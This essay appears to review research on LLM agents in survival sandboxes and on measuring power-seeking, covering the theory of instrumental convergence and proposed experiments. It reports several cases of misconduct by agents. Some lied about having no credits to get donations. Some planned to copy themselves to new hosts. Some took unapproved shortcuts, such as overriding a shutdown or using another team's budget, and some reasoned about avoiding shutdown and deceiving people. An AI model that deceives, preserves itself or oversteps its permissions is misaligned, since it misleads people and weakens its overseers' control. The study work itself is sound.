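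The instructions also encouraged some of the violence. Besides energy, agents needed influence, and their prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to raise it, while noting that physical violence was a crime. The "conflict mediator" was told to create real stakes, with physical confrontation as one suggested method, and the "intel specialist" was told to take what it could. In the Grok town, the specialist punched the mediator within hours, and the mediator immediately hit back. Claude's agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the models clearly differ, but the totals only measure how each model behaves when provoked and tempted.

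The agents did not have to discover the need to survive either, because the prompt included a warning in capitals that they would die at zero energy and gave them the ultimate goal of living, exploring and thriving.

An agent's behaviour and survival also depended on its neighbours. Grok's agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Claude's two agents in the mixed town committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent after another agent had twice burned down its home. Agents could vote to remove one another, and an agent named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Survival time does not distinguish that kind of death from starvation.

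Despite its many measures, the study provides limited evidence about accumulation. The rules forbade hoarding, and a language model checked all 70,489 logged actions for it. The model found none, but it processed only 50 actions at a time, and Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that it could not reliably detect hoarding that way.

They also calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group holds everything. It was 0.59 in the mixed town and 0.48 in the Claude town. Under the usual formula, the maximum is about 0.67 for three survivors and 0.9 for ten, so 0.59 among three agents means that one held roughly nine-tenths of the credits. The coefficient can't establish hoarding, because it would be the same if the three had split ten credits or ten thousand in those proportions.

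In the Claude town, agents repeatedly told others that they had no credits and would shut down without a donation, when the credit ledger showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such claims, counting one claim sent to five agents as five. Checking claims against the ledger gave better evidence of acquisitive behaviour than the Gini coefficient did, and a count of crimes would have missed this behaviour.

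Agents showed little sign of growing ability. They could write new tools and have their town approve them, but the five towns together added only two tools, which agents used nine times in total.

### OpenLife on the real internet

OpenLife's six agents had to survive outside a simulation. Masumori and colleagues ran them for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026. Two agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used a local version of Gemma 4. Each started with $600, and every call to its language model reduced the balance.

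A timer wakes each agent, which then reads files about its identity and policies that it can rewrite. Its memories form a web of short statements, and a language model rates how closely they are related. In a small test with twelve questions about one agent's past, a judge rated this system's answers 2.53 out of 3 for relevance, and the system used 721 tokens per question. Giving the model an index of the whole memory instead scored 2.36 and used 20,226 tokens. Because agents pay for tokens, a memory system that uses fewer of them also helps agents survive longer.

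The first agent, sami, shows how much survival can depend on settings the agent didn't choose. In *$600 to Live*, sami, posting on a developers' site as sami openlife, described a night when its timer woke it every five minutes. It woke more than 40 times and spent $0.85 writing that it was going back to sleep. The researchers then lengthened the interval.

No agent earned enough to support itself. From 9 May the team gave each agent $15 a day, so survival no longer depended on earnings.

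**Self-initiated messages.** Masumori and colleagues classified about 10,500 messages on the chat service Discord. They counted a message as a reaction if somebody else had written in the previous 15 minutes, and as spontaneous otherwise. Almost all messages were reactions at first, but the spontaneous share rose steeply after late April and stayed high.

This share can rise just because a channel becomes quieter. If messages arrive at random, 5% follow 15 minutes of silence at a rate of twelve an hour, compared with 61% at two an hour. Total activity fell after the daily allowance began, so this effect may explain part of the later plateau. The rule also counts slow replies as spontaneous, along with anything an agent writes because its timer has just woken it.

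**Distinct agents.** The team converted the agents' self-directed writing into embeddings and measured how well these separated by agent. The measure, called a silhouette score, is for each text:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the text's average distance from other texts by the same agent, and b is its average distance from texts by the most similar other agent. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. The average score was near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then settled well above its starting level. The average for Discord conversations stayed near zero.

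The agents came to write about different things. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, while another made animations out of text characters. Masumori and colleagues say that the score reflects such concerns and behaviour, not a stable personality. Differences between the underlying models may explain some of the separation, but they don't easily explain why it grew over time. Comparing the two Claude agents with each other, and the two Gemini agents with each other, would remove the effect of these differences.

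**External income.** Around day 79, sami compiled twenty of its essays into a book and put it on sale. On day 85 a stranger bought it for $5, the first money any of the agents had earned without a task from the team. The sale would have covered eight hours of the daily allowance and was less than 1% of sami's first $600. By August, the same agent, blogging as samiopenlife, was advertising three volumes at $5 each in *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me*.

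Masumori and colleagues also report that they saw no harmful escalation, capture of resources or attempts to escape containment. This is mildly reassuring because the agents had a reason to want money. But the agents struggled to get past phone checks and sign-up forms and could barely sell a book, and people monitored them and could stop them at any time. They had few opportunities to seize resources, so the fact that they didn't is weak evidence about their inclinations. The agents did plan for their own continuation by designing a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent to another machine once the group agreed that its host had died.

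### How much the researchers contributed

The rise in self-initiated messages came just after the team rewrote the agents' instructions. The original software described each agent as a personal assistant, told it to stay silent when it had nothing to do, and forbade it to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. In late April, the team removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Agents that are no longer told to stay silent will naturally start more conversations, and Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate emergent behaviour from the effect of changing the instructions.

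The team also merged each agent's separate conversations into one record, introduced the allowance and reworked the information the agents received while the measurements continued. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and built features the agents requested. The team defends these interventions as part of its method, since it wanted to discover what such agents need. That is a reasonable way to develop a system, but it makes the time series nearly useless for working out which intervention caused which result.

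The agents also knew a lot about their situation. According to sami's post, its creator told it on the third day that the $600 was meant to last thirty days, and that it would then have to earn its own living or die. If so, earning money was close to an assigned task. Sami also called its own experience its greatest weapon for making money, so the experiment gave it something to sell as well as a reason to sell it. Later, in *What It's Like to Read a Paper About Yourself*, the agent described itself as both an author and a subject of a follow-up study.

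### Ability, generosity or obedience

*The Energy Society* comes closer to a controlled experiment. Five small models answer multiple-choice questions for energy and pay for every token they generate. The researchers changed one factor at a time and used the same five random seeds throughout. The price of a call is:

C = 0.015 × T × S^α

T is the number of tokens, S is the model's size in billions of parameters, and α sets how much more energy larger models use. When α was 0.5 and each agent was told to maximize its own energy, the three models with about 4 billion parameters survived all 30 rounds in every run. The 8-billion-parameter model lasted 14 rounds on average, and the 9-billion-parameter model lasted about five. When α was 0, every agent survived to the end.

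Survival therefore depended heavily on prices. But setting α to 0 also lowered the token price for every model, by half for the smallest and by two-thirds for the largest. With α at 0, the two larger models earned 1.74 and 1.51 units for each unit they spent. If all five models had paid the smallest models' original price and behaved the same way, those ratios would have been about 0.87 and 0.76, and the larger models would still have lost energy because they wrote more. A fairer test of the size penalty would have kept the average price the same.

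The instructions also affected how long agents survived. Agents told to maximize their own energy never donated any in the main experiment. When told to maximize the group's total energy, one small model used 29% of its actions to donate energy, mostly to revive the larger models, and ran out in two of the five runs. Its ability was the same, but its survival time fell because it followed its instructions.

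Survival time is the weakest of the three scores. It mostly reflects how plentiful resources are, and it can never exceed the length of the run. All ten agents survived in both the Claude and Gemini towns, so the number of survivors doesn't distinguish the two towns. Holdings are hard to interpret because an agent can be poor after feeding its neighbours or having children, and a balance can grow through compounding alone, as in Factorio. Earned income, excluding gifts, comes closest to measuring ability, especially when divided by spending, as *The Energy Society* does. But an agent may have a low income only because nobody lets it open an account.

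A controlled version would need to separate the text about death from death itself:

| | Instructions mention death | Instructions do not mention death |
|---|---|---|
| Agents disappear at zero energy | The usual survival world | Agents can learn of the danger only by watching others disappear |
| Nothing happens at zero energy | Any extra gathering comes from the text | Baseline |

If agents gathered much more food whenever the instructions mentioned death, whether or not they could actually die, the score would mainly measure obedience to the prompt. Removing survival advice from the prompt is a useful first step towards avoiding this. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a food-limited world whose prompt gives no hints about strategy, cooperation or survival.

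The experimenter should also run three simple programs in the same world: one that does nothing, one that acts at random and one that walks to the nearest food. A language-model agent that survives no longer than the food-seeking program has not shown much ability. Each condition needs far more than six trials, with the software and instructions unchanged throughout. On the real internet, the experimenter would also have to record every repair and online account that people give the agents for free, and keep the agents from reading about the project, which may be impossible once the agents write publicly about it themselves.

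In a world where agents must eat to survive, gathering food is not evidence of a general tendency to accumulate. An experimenter could test for one by giving some agents more energy than they could use in the whole run and seeing whether they kept collecting. In the Sugarscape world, GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty, which suggests that at least some models would stop collecting.

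## Testing for resource gathering that nobody asked for

If an agent with no task keeps collecting energy after it has enough for the whole run, it is no longer doing so to survive, and nobody has asked it to. Evaluators want to detect this because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may all gather money, energy or computing power, since these help with most goals. Even an agent with a harmless goal could therefore take resources that people need, or use its resources to make itself harder to stop.

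The main objection is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims, but the attempt might take more time than it was worth and might fail. Hoarding resources would slow down an agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk quickly. An agent's other values may also hold it back. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that people who would find money useful still don't rob banks, because they also care about fairness and the law.

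### Two measures of influence over the future

Empowerment, a measure from artificial life, is the most information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states. If its actions make no difference to what happens, it has none. *Empowerment* (2013) explains that in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one result, the measure has a simple form:

empowerment = log₂(number of distinguishable states the agent can reach)

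An agent that can reach eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of 3 bits. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a short proof. Once the agent has chosen its actions, the result is certain, so the information the actions carry about it equals the uncertainty about it beforehand. That uncertainty is greatest when the agent is equally likely to end up in each reachable state.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead define power by how well an agent could do, on average, over many possible goals. They represent a goal as a set of rewards for being in particular states. Suppose each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose among three takes the best of them, which is worth 0.75 on average. For n outcomes, the average is n / (n + 1). The full definition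 covers agents that collect rewards over time:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent already has. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. E is the average over the possible goals, and the fraction turns a total over the whole future into an average per step. For an agent that picks one of three states and stays there, the formula gives 0.75 again.

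| Reachable outcomes | Empowerment | Power with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 bits | 0.999 |

Empowerment and power are both poor at detecting a growing stockpile. Doubling the number of reachable outcomes adds only one bit of empowerment, and power can never exceed 1, so it can barely rise for an agent that already has a thousand options. Both also describe an agent's position rather than what it was trying to do, so an agent that finds a useful machine by accident still gains empowerment.

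Empowerment also counts outcomes that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, a November 2026 paper, gives the example of an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment. The assistant might choose an interface with broad influence over irrelevant details rather than one that lets the person achieve every goal they might have.

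### What the theorems show

Turner and colleagues compare two states, A and B, where the futures open to an agent in A include a relabelled copy of those open to it in B. They prove that A is more powerful than B under at least as many reassignments of rewards to states as the reverse. With an extra condition, a similar result holds for which choice is optimal. Models often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding shutdown tends to be optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the approach to agents that do not act optimally. However, these results are about the options open to an agent, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

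Thorstad objects that the result depends on how the designer defines the states. Suppose the designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, which would make the danger easy to avoid. If agents would instead treat Dreamland's states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour. This is a serious problem for using these quantities as scores, because dividing one state into a hundred changes the score.

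In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds more support for instrumental convergence. On Tarsney's simplest definition, position A gives an agent more power than position B if the agent can bring about everything from A that it could from B, with the same probabilities, and something else besides. This definition doesn't involve counting states. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A. If A widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might have this effect, but concedes that this is an idealization, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

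We often can't rank such choices by power. Tarsney gives an example with four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance. The table shows the value of each option to different agents.

| Agent's goals | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
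| All outcomes but one are worth 1, and the other is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, and the others are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Random values between 0 and 1, on average | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the best. Averaging over random values hides both preferences because the options come out tied. Tarsney proves that no method of ranking every pair of options can reliably predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The main exception is when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because that would be attractive under almost any goal.

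Gallow also assumes random desires and finds that they favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires or allow more choices later, but finds no such bias towards gathering resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) disputes even the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals. By contrast, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne hold that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power.

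Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney mainly compares positions that an agent could simply choose, while Gallow stresses what the agent must give up to reach them. Both allow that an agent might gather resources when doing so requires giving up little, but neither estimates how often this would happen. Thorstad challenges a stronger claim, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. An evaluator can test for modest hoarding in a sandbox without settling whether that stronger claim is true.

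### Empowerment estimates for language models

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures effective empowerment, which depends on the actions an agent actually takes rather than the best ones available. Neural networks trained on text records of the agent's runs calculate two scores. One measures how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other also takes the agent's action into account. The empowerment estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

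Song and colleagues first tested this on a small grid and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The two methods ranked states similarly, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they stopped telling the agents to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

They then tested four models on four kinds of website. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with the agents' rewards on three of them (0.83 to 0.94) but was unrelated to rewards on the shopping site, where reasoning about prices may have been the harder part. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but simple measures of diversity had even lower correlations, from −0.04 to 0.16.

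Some high scores came from mistakes. In a customer-service test, weak models invented invalid commands and received varied error messages, which raised their scores. In 41% of its runs on the simulated Reddit, one model left for outside websites. Its empowerment looked high because it reached many different pages, but none of them helped with its task.

The study came closest to testing resource gathering with a site where the agent had to find a username and password. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, so the minus sign reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to detect agents that gain more access than anyone intended. This is a promising way to flag moments for people to review. But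 the agent needed to log in to do its task, so the jump is evidence only that it gained access, not that it gained more than it needed.

A more basic problem is that effective empowerment cannot exceed the unpredictability of the agent's actions, so an agent that always picks up the nearest coin scores zero, however rich it becomes. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made their actions vary. In a sandbox with no assigned goal, an agent that only hoards could get a low score even as its resources grow.

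An experimenter with a copy of the world could avoid this by trying every sequence of actions from a saved state. With six possible actions, five steps give 7,776 sequences, which is manageable, but twenty steps give about 3.7 quadrillion. Stockpiles often become useful much later than that.

### Taking more than a task needs

Other researchers give the agent a task and check directly whether it takes more than the task requires. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a Linux computer through a total of 2,800 tasks. They defined the minimum resources and permissions for each task, and a language-model judge flagged anything beyond that minimum.

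The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving corrected rates of 0% to 5.6% for individual models. The judge's average score for acquiring resources was 0.87%. As a check, Azarm and colleagues told one model to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 runs. The judge can therefore detect blatant cases, but people read only a sample of the unflagged tasks, so it may have missed subtle ones.

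Excess was hard to define even when the agent had a task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it saw a list of upcoming tasks and started on them without being asked. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to confusion. They also tuned the judge to ignore unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice, which is reasonable but probably lowered the rates.

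In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied what makes agents take unapproved shortcuts. Each of their seven office-style tasks had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as using another team's budget or keeping a computer running past its planned shutdown. They ran eight variants of each task three times with each of ten models, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

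Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, with rates of about 17% each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. The variants had very different effects:

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Approved procedure cannot succeed | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules vague | +4.8 |
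| Stakes described as critical | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6, compared with a useful one |

The 5.1% includes two variants in which the rules permitted the shortcut, so it is not a rate of rule-breaking. The published differences imply that these variants account for 18 of the 86 cases. Without these variants, the rate is 68 in 1,260, or 5.4%.

When the approved procedure could not succeed, agents took the shortcut in 37 of 210 runs, compared with 4 of 210 in the baseline. The researchers ran a follow-up of this variant with the two Gemini models and the three tasks that had produced the most cases. Agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, which fell to 4 of 18 when the researchers added a reminder of the rules. Giving agents a way to report the obstacle had the same effect.

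The variant with a useless shortcut is the most relevant to a sandbox. Agents had permission to take something that wouldn't help with their task, and they took it in only about 1 run in 210. This is good evidence that these models were not taking whatever they could. But they had a task to do, so the result may not hold for an agent without one.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes it worse

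Reinforcement learning trains a model to get more reward, which might teach it to seek resources. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, October 2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, from different stages of its later training. Each version answered the same 76 prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers contained reasoning such as plans to avoid shutdown or deceive people.

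| Stage | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 11.8% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The peak is also uncertain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at step 200, little more than chance. The final fall is more convincing, because the judges agreed on 88% of the final answers, and 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning while 3 started, compared with the earliest version. A larger version of the model also went from 35.5% at the start to 22.4% at the end.

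This is evidence against a general rule that more reinforcement learning produces more such reasoning, but we can learn little from it about resource gathering. None of the test's six categories is specifically about gathering resources, and the model only described what it would do. The training rewarded answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding, where extra resources usually bring no advantage. Training in a world where stockpiling is useful could have the opposite effect.

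### Baselines for an agent without a task

Azarm and colleagues could call a permission excessive because they knew what each task required. An agent on Cloos and colleagues' island has no task, so no number of cubes is too many. Formal measures of influence also lack a threshold for excess. An evaluator needs another baseline, and several are available.

**Upkeep.** In a world with running costs, the evaluator can subtract from an agent's holdings the most it could still use. For example, a TerraLingua agent with 200 units of energy at step 60 needs at most 40 to reach its 100-step limit, so 160 are surplus. But having a child takes 50 units, so three children would use all but 10 of the surplus. The evaluator therefore has to decide, before seeing the results, which uses count as needs. Where income is uncertain, a sensible agent also keeps a reserve.

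A program that acts at random, one of the controls for survival worlds, also shows how much an agent would pick up just by moving around. This comparison works even when agents don't use up resources to keep running, but an agent that gathers more than the random program could be doing so out of play, habit or curiosity.

**Useless tokens.** The evaluator can add tokens that are as easy to collect as the useful ones but have no use, and tell the agent that they are useless. If the agent collects both kinds equally, it probably just likes collecting, or has learned from games that players pick things up. If it collects only the useful kind, usefulness affects what it collects. This test is the sandbox counterpart of the useless shortcut in *Instrumental Choices*.

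A test reveals little if resources take no time or energy to gather, since even a weak preference is enough to make an agent take them. Requiring more time or energy for each extra unit shows how much the agent will give up for it, which is the question behind Gallow's objection.

One agent's hoarding may be specific to that model or prompt. To test for instrumental convergence, the evaluator should give copies of the agent many unrelated goals that need few resources, and leave some copies without a goal. The hypothesis predicts that copies will gather more than they need under most of the goals.

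Unspent holdings at the end of a run are a weaker baseline, because reserves can be sensible even if they are never used, like insurance. An agent may also spend everything on getting more, which leaves nothing unspent.

The most informative experiment would combine useless tokens, rising prices and varied goals, and start every agent with more than it could use. It would need only a record of what each agent took and gave up, so no language model would have to judge the agents' motives. If, under most of the goals, agents kept paying for useful tokens as prices rose and ignored the useless ones, that would be good evidence of the resource gathering that instrumental convergence predicts.
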